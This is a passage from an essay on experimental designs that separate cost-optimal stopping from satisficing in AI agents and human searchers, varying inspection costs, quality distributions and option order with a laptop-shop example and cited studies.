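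The hidden cost, *h*, can be estimated by converting each observed threshold *a* into the total cost at which it would be optimal, (100 − *a*)²/200, and plotting this total against the stated cost. For a cost-optimal searcher with correct beliefs and a constant hidden cost, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of *h*. For a first-acceptable stopper, the line is flat. A slope of 0.5 would mean that the agent responds to the stated cost but gives it only half its weight, which neither rule predicts.

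The conversion matters because a hidden cost also makes the threshold less sensitive to the stated cost. When the stated cost rises from 0.5 to 8, the threshold falls by 30 points without a hidden cost but by only 21 with one of 2.5, even though the agent optimizes just as carefully in both cases.

### Eight prices for opening a box

*Cognitive Models of Optimal Sequential Search with Recall* (Bhatia, He and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this kind on people. In each of 80 rounds, participants saw 35 closed boxes, each holding between 100 and 999 gems. They knew that every number in this range was equally likely. Opening a box cost 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 25 or 50 gems, with ten rounds at each price, and participants could return to any box they had opened. One randomly chosen round paid a cent per gem. Study 1 showed each box's contents as a number, and Study 2 showed them as a picture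 of a pile of gems. The analysis included 46 people from each study.

The optimal threshold in this game falls from 958 gems at the lowest price to 700 at the highest. A cost-optimal searcher would open 10.32 boxes per round on average, but participants opened 3.90 in Study 1 and 3.44 in Study 2. In more than half the rounds, they settled for a box below the optimal threshold. Even so, participants in Study 1 earned 783 gems per round, only 9 percent less than the 863 they would have earned by searching optimally.

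Still, participants opened more boxes when boxes cost less to open. They also seemed to use some kind of threshold, since they chose the last box they opened in 86 percent of rounds.

To find out what set those thresholds, Bhatia and colleagues fitted several rules to each person's choices. One was optimal search with only the stated cost, and others added a hidden effort cost, risk aversion or both. Two further rules did not depend on the stated cost. One used a fixed threshold, and the other used a threshold that rose or fell steadily during the search. The fixed threshold best described only 7 percent of participants in Study 1 and 2 percent in Study 2, and the moving threshold best described another 9 and 11 percent. A rule that depends on the stated cost best described the rest, about 85 percent in each study.

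The best model overall added an effort cost, risk aversion, and random errors that are more likely near the threshold to optimal search. The median effort cost was 2.59 gems per box in Study 1 and 5.12 in Study 2, more than the stated price in several conditions. In Study 1, the model's predictions of how many boxes people opened were off by 0.34 on average, compared with 6.43 for optimal search without these additions.

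Optimal search based only on the stated cost fit the data worst. Bhatia and colleagues compared the models using a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters, with lower scores being better. In Study 1, plain optimal search scored 16,846, the fixed threshold 15,679 and the best model 14,207. A researcher who compared only the two textbook rules, plain optimal search and the fixed threshold, would have classed these people as satisficers, even though they searched longer as the cost fell. A test therefore has to include an optimizer with a hidden cost among the models it compares.

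Estimates of the hidden cost also depend on the model's other parameters. Risk aversion, a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average, lowers the threshold just as a hidden cost does, because only the current box's value is certain. When Bhatia and colleagues left risk aversion out of the model, the median estimate of effort cost in Study 1 rose from 2.59 gems to 11.49.

Researchers can tell the two influences apart by comparing their effects at different prices. An effort cost adds the same amount to every price, so it matters most when the price is low, while in this model risk aversion matters most when the price is high. With the median estimates from Study 1, the effort model's threshold falls from about 850 gems at the lowest price to 667 at the highest, and the risk-aversion model's falls from about 909 to 570. Bhatia and colleagues say their experiment cannot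 measure precisely how much each influence contributes.

Random mistakes can also look like a hidden cost, because an agent that fails to stop when it should can still stop at the next step, but one that stops too soon cannot resume. Suppose an agent in the running example has a threshold of 80 at a cost of 2 but makes the wrong decision one time in ten. It inspects about 3.7 options on average instead of five, and 29 percent of its searches end below 80. If we inferred its threshold from the average length of its searches, we would put it near 73 and conclude that the agent had a hidden cost of about 1.7 points, when it has none. We should therefore estimate the threshold from individual decisions, allowing for errors.

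At very low prices, participants opened somewhat more boxes than the winning model predicted. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that people may neglect a cost as small as a cent. An experimenter can guard against this by including prices large enough to make a visible difference to the score.

### Free inspections

If an inspection costs nothing, the reservation value rises to 100. A cost-optimal searcher with no hidden cost would open all twenty pages and take the best, unless it found a perfect 100 first. An agent with a fixed standard of 80 would still stop after about five pages. This looks like the cleanest test, since it seems to leave an optimizer no reason to stop early.

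However, an early stop is still ambiguous, because a hidden cost can make it optimal. When inspections are free, a hidden cost of 2 points lowers the optimal threshold to 80, and even half a point lowers it to 90. Bhatia and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Reutskaja and colleagues in which people also often stopped before their time was up, although looking at another option was free. Bhatia and colleagues cite this as a sign that searching itself takes effort.

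An agent that opens every page is also hard to interpret, because it could be optimizing or it could have a habit of looking at everything. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), models made an average of 0.620 searches per question when 0.364 would have been enough, or about 70 percent more than they needed. The analysis found the smaller number by cutting each series of searches short and checking the answer. This measures waste in hindsight, since a model cannot know before a search that it will be unnecessary. Still, the result shows that an experimenter should not expect every agent to err on the side of stopping early.

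The free condition is most useful in combination with the others. If the agent has correct beliefs, its hidden cost can be calculated from its threshold when inspections are free, and then used to predict its thresholds at all the other prices. For example, if an agent stops at 80 when inspections are free because it has a hidden cost of 2 points per inspection, it should stop at about 55 when inspections cost 8 points. If it stops at 80 because it has a fixed standard, it should stop at 80 again. An agent that opens all twenty pages both when they are free and when they cost 8 points each is not weighing the cost either, but its habit is to search everything rather than to stop at a fixed standard.

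The experimenter can also try to change the hidden cost, as Caplin, Dean and Martin did by making the sums longer. In the laptop shop, this could mean putting two thousand words of product description above the score, or requiring three clicks to reach it. If the agent's threshold drops while the stated price stays the same, the extra reading or clicking probably adds to the agent's hidden cost.

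### Money already spent

A cost-optimal searcher considers the cost of the next inspection but ignores past costs, because stopping would not recover them. *BEACON* (2025), which applies search theory to deciding how many answers to sample from a language model, states that the best threshold depends on the distribution of values and the cost of a sample, not on how many samples the searcher has already taken.

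A test of this could charge 20 points for the first page in some runs and the usual 2 in others, with every later page priced at 2. If the pages show 34, 71, 58 and 83, a cost-optimal searcher takes the 83 in both versions. Changing the first page's price is better than comparing long searches with short ones, because it varies the amount spent without changing the number of steps. A long search costs more but also takes more steps, and each step may take more effort as the search goes on, as it seemed to for de Lara and Dean's participants.

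A first-acceptable stopper with a standard of 80 also takes the 83 both times, so the check doesn't separate the two main rules. It can detect another kind of satisficer, one that applies its standard to the final score. Suppose such an agent wants at least 70 points after costs. In the ordinary version, it has spent 8 points by the fourth page, so it needs a value of at least 78 and takes the 83. With the entry fee, it has spent 26 points, so it needs at least 96 and keeps looking.

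A test that varied only the cost per inspection would give a misleading result for this agent, which becomes more selective as the cost rises when it should become less so. At half a point per inspection, it accepts a score of 70.5 on the first page. At 8 points, it requires 78 on the first page, 86 on the second and 94 on the third, and no later page can score high enough. A researcher who checked only whether cost affects the agent's behavior would count this as evidence for cost-optimal search.

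People may also take past spending into account. Bhatia and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment by Kogut in which the first step of a search cost much more than the later ones, and the earlier expense seemed to influence some participants. In their own game, the screen showed the total spent so far throughout each round. An experimenter can run an agent's search with and without this total to see whether displaying it changes when the agent stops.

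### When an agent ignores the price

An agent that stops at the first acceptable option should keep the same threshold when the cost of inspection changes. But an agent can also ignore the cost because it doesn't know what another inspection is worth. For example, in the box game used by Ding and colleagues, Qwen3-8B usually strayed from the optimal policy until the prompt gave it the odds.

In their file-reading task, the same problem looks very much like a fixed habit. The agent has to load a data file without knowing its format. It can test one feature of the format at a time, or write a program based on a guess and run it. Both actions reduce the final reward, and Ding and colleagues varied the relative size of the reductions, so that running the program reduced the reward as much as half a test, one test, two tests or four tests would. Running a guess without testing first is often worthwhile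 when the program reduces the reward only a little, but testing first is safer when it reduces the reward a lot.

The agent tested first at every one of these price ratios, both when Ding and colleagues only prompted it and after they trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a model more reward as it practices a task. The training covered all four ratios and subtracted the costs from the reward, so the agent had a strong incentive to adapt. An observer could easily have concluded that it followed a fixed rule regardless of price.

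Ding and colleagues then gave the agent estimates, based on the file's name, of how likely each format was. With these estimates, the agent sometimes ran the program before testing anything, and did so more often when running it had a lower cost. The agent could already respond to costs, but it had lacked the probabilities it needed to compare its options. It did not learn these probabilities from ordinary training, even though the training examples contained the link between file names and formats.

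A sample of the model's reasoning from the box game supports this reading. There were three boxes, the model did not have the odds, and each check would cut the reward to a fifth of its size. The model assumed that all three boxes were equally likely to hold the prize, calculated that guessing immediately was worth a third of the prize and that checking first was worth less, and decided to guess. This was correct given those beliefs, but one of the boxes actually had a 68 percent chance of holding the prize.

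*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) provides similar evidence from single decisions rather than searches, in which models accepted or declined contracts to attempt tasks. Their decisions were roughly rational given their own reported chances of success, with some aversion to risk. All the models accepted contracts quite consistently when their estimate was above a certain level. These results show that a model can make poor choices by applying a reasonable rule to poor estimates.

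However, even when the prompt gave the probabilities, Qwen3-8B followed the optimal policy in only 20 percent of box games with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In one game, it first checked a box with a 4 percent chance of holding the prize. So an agent that ignores the cost of each step may lack the beliefs it needs or may fail to do the calculation, and neither means that it has an aspiration level.

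An experimenter who finds a flat threshold can test for this by supplying the information and calculations the agent may lack, one at a time. The instructions in the running example already describe the distribution, so the experimenter can next ask the agent how likely the next page is to beat an 85, and by how much on average. If the agent gets this wrong, the experimenter can give it the correct figures, 15 percent and 7.5 points, in a new set of runs, and add the expected gain, about 1.1 points, in a further set. If the agent then goes on past 85 when inspections cost half a point, it was missing information or a calculation. If it still takes the 85, the case for a fixed standard is much stronger. But a prompt that states both the expected gain and the cost nearly makes the decision for the agent. It shows what the agent can do with help, which may differ from what it does on an ordinary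 task.

Ding and colleagues' results also confirm that an agent's score is weak evidence of whether it adapts to costs. In the file-reading task, the trained agent that always tested first earned an average reward of 0.259, and the one that adapted to costs earned 0.268. The difference between them was not statistically significant when running the program cost two or four times as much as a test.

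Qwen3-8B is a small model, and larger ones may do better without help. In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested several larger models on tasks in which every action has a price and the agent has a budget. For example, a keyword search costs 18 units, and a call to a more thorough research tool costs 260. They also varied the budget for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from too small for the expensive option to more than enough. The model went from using the expensive option in none of the tasks to using it in only 3 percent.

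This is weak evidence of satisficing, even though it looks like indifference to cost, because the experiment varied the agent's budget but not the cost of each step. We also don't know how much benefit GPT-5.4 predicted from the research tool. If it predicted that the tool would probably not help, it had little reason to use it at any budget. Other models overspent instead. On tasks that a low-cost search could solve, Anthropic's Sonnet exceeded the budget 74 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 99 percent of the time.

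*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varied the price of a step. Six open models, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, answered 500 questions and could pay for a web search on each from a total budget of $10,000. The price of a search ranged from nothing to $10,000, the entire budget. Most models searched less as the price rose, though they regularly overspent. Models from the Llama and Mistral families reacted only weakly to the price.

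The way the prompt presented the price made a large difference. These results come from a version that told the model how many searches it could still afford. Another version gave the price, the budget and the number of searches so far, and left the model to calculate how many more it could afford. All the models then failed to keep their searching within bounds, although the information was equivalent. A stopping test should therefore give the cost in the same units as the score, and check that the agent can say what its score would be if it stopped now.

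The search budget in this experiment was separate from the score, so searching did not lower a model's score, and the best policy was to save searches for the questions where they would help most. The results therefore show that many models respond to a price, but not whether they weigh it against the gain from another search. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* charges each call against the reward for a correct answer, and the smaller models still kept searching until the deadline.

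## Shifting the distribution of quality

An experimenter can keep the cost of an inspection at 2 points and change the quality distribution instead, since the reservation value depends on both. This needs some care because most changes to the distribution also affect how long an agent with a fixed standard searches.

### Why better options are a weak test

Suppose the experimenter makes good laptops more common, so that 40 percent of scores instead of 20 percent fall between 80 and 100, with the rest still spread evenly below 80. An agent with a fixed standard of 80 now makes 2.5 inspections on average instead of five. The cost-optimal searcher's average also falls, from five to about 3.5, because although its reservation value rises to about 86, scores above 86 are now more common than scores above 80 used to be.

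Adding 10 points to every score is worse, because a researcher who took a change in search length as a sign of optimization would misclassify both agents. The cost-optimal searcher's reservation value rises to 90, which one option in five still reaches, so it still makes five inspections on average. The agent with the fixed standard now finds 30 percent of options acceptable, so its average falls to 3.3.

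An experiment on people shows the difficulty. In *A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior*, Baumann, Singmann and colleagues (2020) had 272 participants buy plane tickets from sequences of ten prices. Looking at another price was free, but participants could not return to a ticket they had refused and had to take the tenth if they reached it. In a scarce condition, most prices were not far below $200 and a few fell toward $40. In a plentiful condition, most prices were near the minimum of $120 and a few rose toward $400. The average price was about $170 in both. A third condition had a symmetric distribution.

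People looked at more tickets when bargains were scarce. Someone who accepts anything under $150 would too, because about a fifth of the prices in the scarce condition are that low, compared with about two fifths in the plentiful one. Baumann and colleagues report that an optimal searcher would instead search longer when bargains are plentiful, but the price distributions they give do not seem to support this. Calculated backward from the tenth ticket, the optimal search lasts about five and a half tickets on average in the scarce condition and a little over four in the plentiful one. If this calculation is right, a fixed standard and optimal search both predict the longer searches people made when bargains were scarce.

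Measuring thresholds instead of search lengths helps distinguish optimizers from satisficers with a fixed standard, but a satisficer's standard can also change with the distribution. After the ten-point shift, a planted option worth 85 shows whether an agent's threshold is 80 or 90. An agent that wants an option 30 points better than the average would also move from 80 to 90, because the average has risen from 50 to 60. It would be classified as an optimizer even though it ignores costs and the expected gain from searching.

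### Stretching the upper tail

A better design keeps the chance of an acceptable option fixed and changes only how good the acceptable options are. In the running example, 80 percent of scores fall between 0 and 80, and 20 percent between 80 and 100. The experimenter keeps these shares but spreads the top 20 percent evenly between 80 and 160.

If an agent's best option so far is worth *b*, with *b* at least 80, the next one now has a 0.2 × (160 − *b*)/80 chance of being better, and the average improvement if it is better is (160 − *b*)/2. The expected gain is the product, (160 − *b*)²/800. It equals the inspection cost of 2 points when *b* is 120, so the reservation value rises from 80 to 120. One option in ten is worth at least that much, so the cost-optimal searcher makes ten inspections on average instead of five. It finds an option worth 140 on average, spends 20 points on inspections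 and scores 120. An agent with a fixed standard of 80 still makes five inspections on average and scores 110.

The experimenter can even show the agent the same pages in both conditions. Take the sequence 34, 71, 58 and 83 again. Under the original distribution, the cost-optimal searcher stops at the 83. Under the stretched one it goes on, because another look now gains 7.4 points on average instead of 1.4. The first-acceptable stopper takes the 83 both times. The only difference between the two runs is the sentence in the instructions that describes the scores. (As in the cost test, a list of fifty options is safer than one of twenty.)

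A hidden cost cannot explain a threshold that stays the same after the stretch. For an agent holding an option below 80, the stretch adds exactly 6 points to the expected gain from another inspection, and a hidden cost that was already there does not cancel that increase. With a hidden cost of 2.5 points, for example, the best threshold moves from 70 to 100. Risk aversion is also a weak explanation, because the stretch makes some options better and none worse.

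The theory behind this design comes from *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979), which gives the optimal rule for opening closed boxes that may differ in cost and in the distribution of their rewards. Weitzman points out that rearranging the probabilities below a box's reservation value in any way leaves that value unchanged, whereas spreading out the rewards at the top raises it, because the only reason to open a box now is the chance of a reward high enough to end the search.

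In Weitzman's example, a company chooses between two research projects and will use at most one. Alpha costs 15 and saves the company either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a one in five chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. With future savings discounted at 10 percent per period, the best plan starts with omega, even though omega alone is worth only 19.7 and alpha alone is worth 55.5. The company can still turn to alpha if omega fails, so the plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for the best plan that starts with alpha.

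Stretching the top fifth also raises the average score, from 50 to 56. An experimenter can hold the average at 50 by spreading the other 80 percent over 0 to 65 instead of 0 to 80, and the reservation value is still 120. In *Search*, a survey of the theory, McMillan and Rothschild (1994) give the general result that a more dispersed distribution with the same average has a higher reservation value. An agent that sets its standard by the average would have no reason to change it.

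A satisficer could also set its standard relative to the best score on offer. If an agent wants 80 percent of the maximum, raising the maximum from 100 to 160 moves its standard from 80 to 128, which is close to the optimal standard of 120. The experimenter can distinguish this agent from an optimal searcher by making the top score rare. Suppose one option in a hundred scores 160, 19 are spread over 80 to 100, and the other 80 are spread over 0 to 80. The reservation value is then only about 84, but this agent still requires 128 and needs a hundred inspections on average to find it.

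No experiment on AI agents appears to have changed only the upper tail of the quality distribution. *BEACON* notes that distributions with heavier upper tails have higher reservation values, but the researchers wrote the stopping rule into the software, so the paper doesn't show how a model stops when it can choose for itself. Ding and colleagues changed the information their model had about the odds, but not the size of the prize.

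### Changing only the poor options

The natural control changes only the values below 80. If the lower 80 percent of scores run from 0 to 40 instead of from 0 to 80, the expected gain from another inspection is still 2 points for an agent holding an 80. Both the cost-optimal searcher and the agent with a fixed standard of 80 still make five inspections on average.

When the average falls from 50 to 34, an agent that requires 30 points more than the average lowers its standard from 80 to 64. But no option is now worth between 40 and 80, so the agent never sees a 70 it could accept, and planting one would contradict the instructions. Raising the poor options works better. If the lower 80 percent of options run from 40 to 80, the average is 66 and this agent's standard rises to 96, so it rejects the 83 that the other two agents accept.

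The table gives each agent's threshold, with its average number of inspections in parentheses, for a cost of 2 points and an unlimited supply of options.

| Scores | Average score | Cost-optimal | Fixed at 80 | 30 above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 80 (5) | 80 (5) | 80 (5) |
| All 10 points higher | 60 | 90 (5) | 80 (3.3) | 90 (5) |
| Top fifth from 80 to 160 | 56 | 120 (10) | 80 (5) | 86 (5.4) |
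| Others from 0 to 40 | 34 | 80 (5) | 80 (5) | 64 (5) |
| Others from 40 to 80 | 66 | 80 (5) | 80 (5) | 96 (25) |

The control also guards against the possibility that the agent reacts to any new wording about the scores. An agent that raises its threshold when the top of the distribution is stretched, but keeps it the same when the bottom moves, is responding to the part that affects the value of checking another option.

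### When the agent has to learn the distribution

All these predictions assume that the agent knows the distribution. If it doesn't, it also learns something about the unopened options from each inspection, and the optimal rule changes.

*Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) sets out the problem for a searcher who knows only that the distribution is one of several candidates. Let *b* be the best value so far and α the searcher's current odds for the candidates. The value of being in that position is

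J(*b*, α) = max{ *b*, −*c* + E[ J(max(*b*, X), α′) ] },

where X is the next value and α′ the odds after seeing it. The searcher either takes *b* or pays *c*, looks at another option, revises its odds and faces the same choice again. With a known distribution, the best value so far was all that counted. Here two searchers holding the same option may rightly make different decisions, because they have seen different things on the way.

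A small example shows how this affects a threshold. Suppose a shop is equally likely to be good or poor. Every laptop in a poor shop scores 70, while in a good shop one in five scores 100 and the rest score 70. Viewing another page deducts 2 points. For an agent holding a 70, another look gains an average of 6 points before the deduction in a good shop and nothing in a poor one. An agent that doesn't know which kind of shop it is in has to weigh these gains by how likely each kind is.

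| Pages opened, all showing 70 | Chance that the shop is good | Expected gain from another page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 39% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 34% | 2.03 |
| 4 | 29% | 1.7 |

The cost-optimal learner keeps searching after each of the first three pages and stops after the fourth. In the log, it rejects a 70 three times and then accepts one, so it looks just like a satisficer that lowered its aspiration level after repeatedly finding nothing acceptable.

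Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, worked out the general argument for a buyer who cannot return to earlier sellers. Rothschild thought it absurd to assume, as economists had, that buyers know how prices are distributed, since even economists knew little about it. Rothschild's buyer knows which prices are possible but not how common each one is, and revises an initial estimate after every quote. This buyer has a set of acceptable prices rather than one critical price. The set generally grows as the search goes on, because a buyer who keeps hearing high prices becomes discouraged and more willing to pay them. Rothschild shows that the number of visits has a limit, by which point the buyer has either bought something or become discouraged enough to accept any price.

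The set of acceptable options need not have a single cutoff. Suppose that every laptop in one shop scores 60, while in another shop, half score 70 and half score 100. An agent that doesn't know which shop it is in should accept a 60, because finding one means the shop has nothing better. It should refuse a 70, because the next page has an even chance of showing a 100. An optimizing agent can therefore accept a worse option and refuse a better one. Rothschild gives conditions under which a single cutoff does hold, but they restrict the buyer's initial beliefs.

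Rothschild also proves that a lower search cost makes a buyer more selective whatever the buyer's initial beliefs. The corresponding result for more dispersed prices holds only for a special class of beliefs. So a test that changes the search cost can still work when the agent has some ignorance about the distribution, but a test that changes the distribution depends much more on what the agent believes.

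### Why a log shows thresholds falling but rarely rising

A learner should raise its threshold after good news and lower it after bad news, but the log will contain mostly decreases. An option good enough to make the learner more demanding is usually also good enough to accept, so the search ends before the higher threshold can show in its choices. Casner (2020), in *Learning while shopping*, calls this the selection effect.

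Casner tested this on 81 people. They drew values between 0 and 700 from a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 100 and lost 5 points per draw. Before each draw, they typed in the lowest value they would accept, and a draw above that minimum ended the search. In half the searches they knew that the mean was 350, and in the other half they knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere from 150 to 550.

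If the searcher knows the mean, the lowest value they should accept is 475 throughout the search. If they don't know the mean, this minimum starts at 593, because a high first draw suggests that more high values are to come. A searcher who draws 550 first should therefore continue. If the second draw is 520, the minimum falls to about 540, and the searcher should go back and take the 550.

The minimum trended downward in about 70 percent of searches with an unknown mean, but also in about half of those with a known mean, where there was nothing to learn. Only 11 percent of the 1,724 recorded changes were increases. The value a person had just drawn affected the next change only when the mean was unknown, as one would expect from learning. Time spent searching also lowered people's minimums, which Casner attributes partly to fatigue. When Casner raised the charge for a draw to 25 points for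 another 72 people, the two conditions differed much less.

Few of these people searched optimally, and it would be unfair to expect them to, since a computer needed nearly an hour to calculate the optimal minimums for the values they had seen. Twenty-five participants regularly used a simpler method. They set a high minimum and kept it for a few draws to see what was on offer before adjusting it. Neither of the two textbook rules describes them well, because they had a standard but were also trying to learn the distribution.

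With an AI agent, an experimenter can look for the missing increases by restarting a copy of the run at the point where the agent is about to buy the 83. In the copy, that laptop has just sold out, and the experimenter records what the agent accepts next. The instructions have to mention from the start that laptops can sell out. A learner that took the 83 as a sign that the shop's laptops are better than it had expected should now have a higher standard for accepting one.

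### Standards that follow experience

A threshold can also fall because the aspiration level adapts, as Simon thought aspiration levels do. In *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level*, van Baal (2026) proposes a simple version in which the most a buyer will pay moves toward the lowest price found so far. The buyer doesn't estimate a distribution or work out what another visit is worth.

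In van Baal's online experiment, 428 people bought unnamed products from lists of five or ten sellers. Visiting a seller cost 5 or 20 euros of play money, and nobody told the participants how prices were distributed. Before the first visit and after each price they refused, they stated the most they would pay, under a procedure that made it best to answer truthfully. Their limit rose by 35 cents for each euro that the lowest price so far was above their previous limit, and fell by 78 cents for each euro that it was below. Limits also drifted slightly downward. On these estimates, a buyer with a limit of 300 euros whose lowest price so far was 340 would raise the limit to about 305.

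The adaptive model fitted better than one based on optimal learning, with a typical error of 14.3 euros compared with 20.7. Van Baal does not regard the comparison as conclusive. Caution is justified because the adaptive model used each person's previous limit to predict the next one, and the learning model did not. People's limits change slowly, so using the previous limit gives any model a large advantage.

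De Lara and Dean's main treatment has the same problem. A poor option there suggested that the whole set was poor, so even an optimizer's threshold should have depended on the search history. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2026) describes this effect as a positive correlation between the options from the searcher's point of view.

Auster and Che study a searcher who knows nothing about the distribution and tries to minimize its greatest possible regret. In their main case, each box holds either a prize or nothing. The searcher plans for the possibility that exactly one box holds a prize, in which case each empty box makes the remaining ones more promising. With many boxes left, it hesitates after each one, but once few enough remain, it may open them all. Bad draws can therefore discourage one sensible searcher and encourage another, so there is no single optimal response to a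 bad draw unless the experimenter controls what the agent believes at the start.

### Announcing the distribution

The experimenter can separate learning from an adaptive standard by telling the agent the distribution, which leaves a cost-optimal searcher nothing to learn. The experimenter then compares searches that start badly with searches that start better. One run might show 12, 8, 31 and 75, and another 71, 58, 66 and 75. If the agent knows that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, another look after the 75 gains 3.1 points on average and costs 2, so a cost-optimal searcher continues in both runs. An agent whose standard adapts to the scores it has seen is more likely to take the 75 after the poor start. Both runs have the same number of steps and the same total cost, so fatigue and past spending can't explain the difference.

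In a second condition, the experimenter doesn't announce the distribution. The table shows whether a poor start should make each agent easier to please.

| Agent | Distribution announced | Distribution not announced |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard | No | No |
| Standard that follows experience | Yes | Yes |
| Cost-optimal searcher | No | Usually |

The second condition works best if the experimenter follows Casner and tells the agent which distributions are possible without saying which one it faces. A language model given no information will still have guesses, such as that scores run up to 100, and the experimenter cannot compute an optimal threshold from unrecorded guesses. Starting each run with an empty memory matters here too, because an agent that remembered earlier runs could learn the distribution the experimenter is trying to withhold. When Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues had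 people search repeatedly from unchanging distributions, the participants came close to optimal stopping with practice.

Announcing a distribution doesn't guarantee that the agent uses it. Baumann and colleagues checked their participants' knowledge by having them draw a histogram of a hundred further prices. For an agent, the experimenter can ask what share of the unopened pages score above 80 and what the highest possible score is. These questions are worth asking a copy of the run both before the first page and after several bad ones. If the agent says 20 percent at the start and 10 percent after three low scores, it has stopped believing the instructions, and a lower threshold may be the best response to its revised belief.

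An agent may state the odds correctly and still not work out what they imply for its next step. Casner cites an older experiment by Rapoport and Tversky in which people did not reach the optimal amount of search even after weeks of training on a distribution. If an agent's threshold slides even though it states the odds correctly, that is evidence against cost-optimal search, but it doesn't show whether the agent has an adaptive aspiration level or is miscalculating. Giving the agent the expected gain after each page, as in the cost test, helps to distinguish the two.

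## Randomizing the order of options

The order of the options affects what an agent chooses under both cost-optimal search and first-acceptable stopping. An agent with a threshold of 80 buys a laptop that scores 83 if it sees that one before a laptop that scores 97, and buys the 97 if the order is reversed. It does this whether it calculated that threshold or just treats 80 as good enough. Even when 80 is the optimal threshold, the agent finds the best laptop in a list of twenty only about a third of the time. An order effect therefore doesn't show which rule the agent is following.

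Order effects can look like a sign of satisficing because satisficing is usually contrasted with comparing all the options. *A Satisficing Choice Model* stresses that satisficing, unlike most earlier models of consumer choice, depends on the order in which people evaluate the options. The study recorded how people searched as well as what they chose, and its satisficing model predicted new choices better than a standard model in which people compare all the options at once. But a cost-optimal model also depends on order, so it could have beaten the standard model for the same reason.

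The experimenter still has to shuffle the options, because an option's position in a real shop often reflects its quality. If a shop lists twenty laptops from best to worst, the first is worth 80 or more in 99 runs out of 100, so an agent that always buys the first laptop it opens behaves almost exactly like one with a threshold of 80. In a shuffled list, the first laptop reaches 80 in only one run in five, and the two agents behave differently in nearly all the other runs.

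The instructions should also state that the order is random. Otherwise, an agent that has used many search engines may expect the best results at the top. It would then expect the next page to be worse than the announced distribution implies, and given that belief, stopping early could be optimal.

### A taste for position

An agent that buys the laptop at the top of the list may have decided to stop searching there, or it may favor whatever is at the top. An experimenter can measure this preference separately by showing all the options at once, which leaves nothing to search.

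*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* randomized the positions of eight products in two rows of four, with all the information visible. Its estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 was 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 favored the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the last two. Telling a model to ignore position did not reduce the effect significantly. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a measurement on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

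In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) found an even stronger position bias when models chose between two software tools with identical descriptions. Two small OpenAI models chose the first-listed tool about 86 percent of the time. In a smaller exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it only 21 percent of the time. For the smallest model, position no longer affected the choice when one tool did not cover the region or language the task needed.

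In the laptop shop, a preference for certain list positions may affect only which page the agent opens first. That is harmless if the list is shuffled, because every unopened page then has the same chance of showing a good laptop. The preference is a problem if the agent accepts a laptop scoring 76 at the top of the list but rejects one with the same score at the bottom. The experimenter can check for this by estimating separate acceptance thresholds for laptops in the upper and lower halves of the list. Under both stopping rules, the two thresholds should be equal.

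### Balancing the orders

Shuffling balances positions only on average, and in a few dozen runs a planted value may land near the top too often. Two studies of AI shoppers balance positions exactly. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) presents each of 3,600 hotel choices to models in both the original order and a swapped one. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) studies sales phrases attached to one of two matched products. For each pair of products and each price difference, the phrase appears equally often on each product, and the product with the phrase appears equally often in each position.

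In a stopping test, the experimenter can run each list in one order and then in reverse, and place each planted value equally often on the second, third and fourth page the agent opens. This balance has to hold at every inspection cost. If a planted value of 70 usually came second when the cost was low and fourth when it was high, a difference in the agent's stopping threshold could come from either the cost or the position.

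Balancing the order of options keeps a preference for one position from favoring one option over another, but it doesn't remove the preference. Buecheler and colleagues point out that an agent that always takes the first option chooses each product half the time in a balanced test, just as an indifferent agent would. Kireyev therefore calculates how often each model picks the option shown earlier, and excludes any model that does so less than 15 or more than 85 percent of the time. Five of 28 models failed this check.

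The laptop shop needs a different check, because one search in five should end at the first page when an inspection costs 2 points. The experimenter can put a laptop worth 20 points on the first page. An agent that buys it is probably not searching at all, so its observed threshold means little.

### Telling the agent how the list is sorted

The order of options can distinguish the two rules if the agent knows what that order implies about the unopened pages. Suppose a shop lists five laptops, and the agent must open their pages in the listed order, losing 2 points for each page. The first three laptops score 20, 45 and 82. If the order is random, opening another page would improve on the 82 by an average of 1.6 points, which is less than the 2-point deduction. A cost-optimal searcher therefore takes the 82, as does an agent with a fixed standard of 80.

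In other runs, the instructions explain that the laptops are sorted from worst to best. The two unopened laptops must then be worth between 82 and 100, and the next one is worth 88 on average. Opening it gains an average of 6 points for a cost of 2, so the cost-optimal searcher continues, while the first-acceptable stopper still takes the 82. Only the sentence about the order differs between the two conditions. A cost-optimal searcher would stop at the 82 in the sorted list only if another look had a hidden cost of more than 4 points.

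The agent must not be able to choose which page to open. If it could, a cost-optimal searcher would start with the last laptop, and a satisficer might too, because its fixed standard doesn't determine where its search starts.

Sorting from best to worst gives a weaker test. Suppose there are three laptops and the first is worth 62. The cost-optimal searcher buys it immediately, because the other two can only be worse, and scores 60. A strict first-acceptable stopper opens all three, finds none worth at least 80, goes back to the first and scores 56. The best of three laptops is worth less than 80 in about half of all runs, so such cases are common.

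An agent that keeps searching here is ignoring what it knows about the remaining laptops. But an agent that stops could still be a satisficer that lowers its standard when it realizes the standard can't be met, as Simon thought people do.

### Revealing one better option

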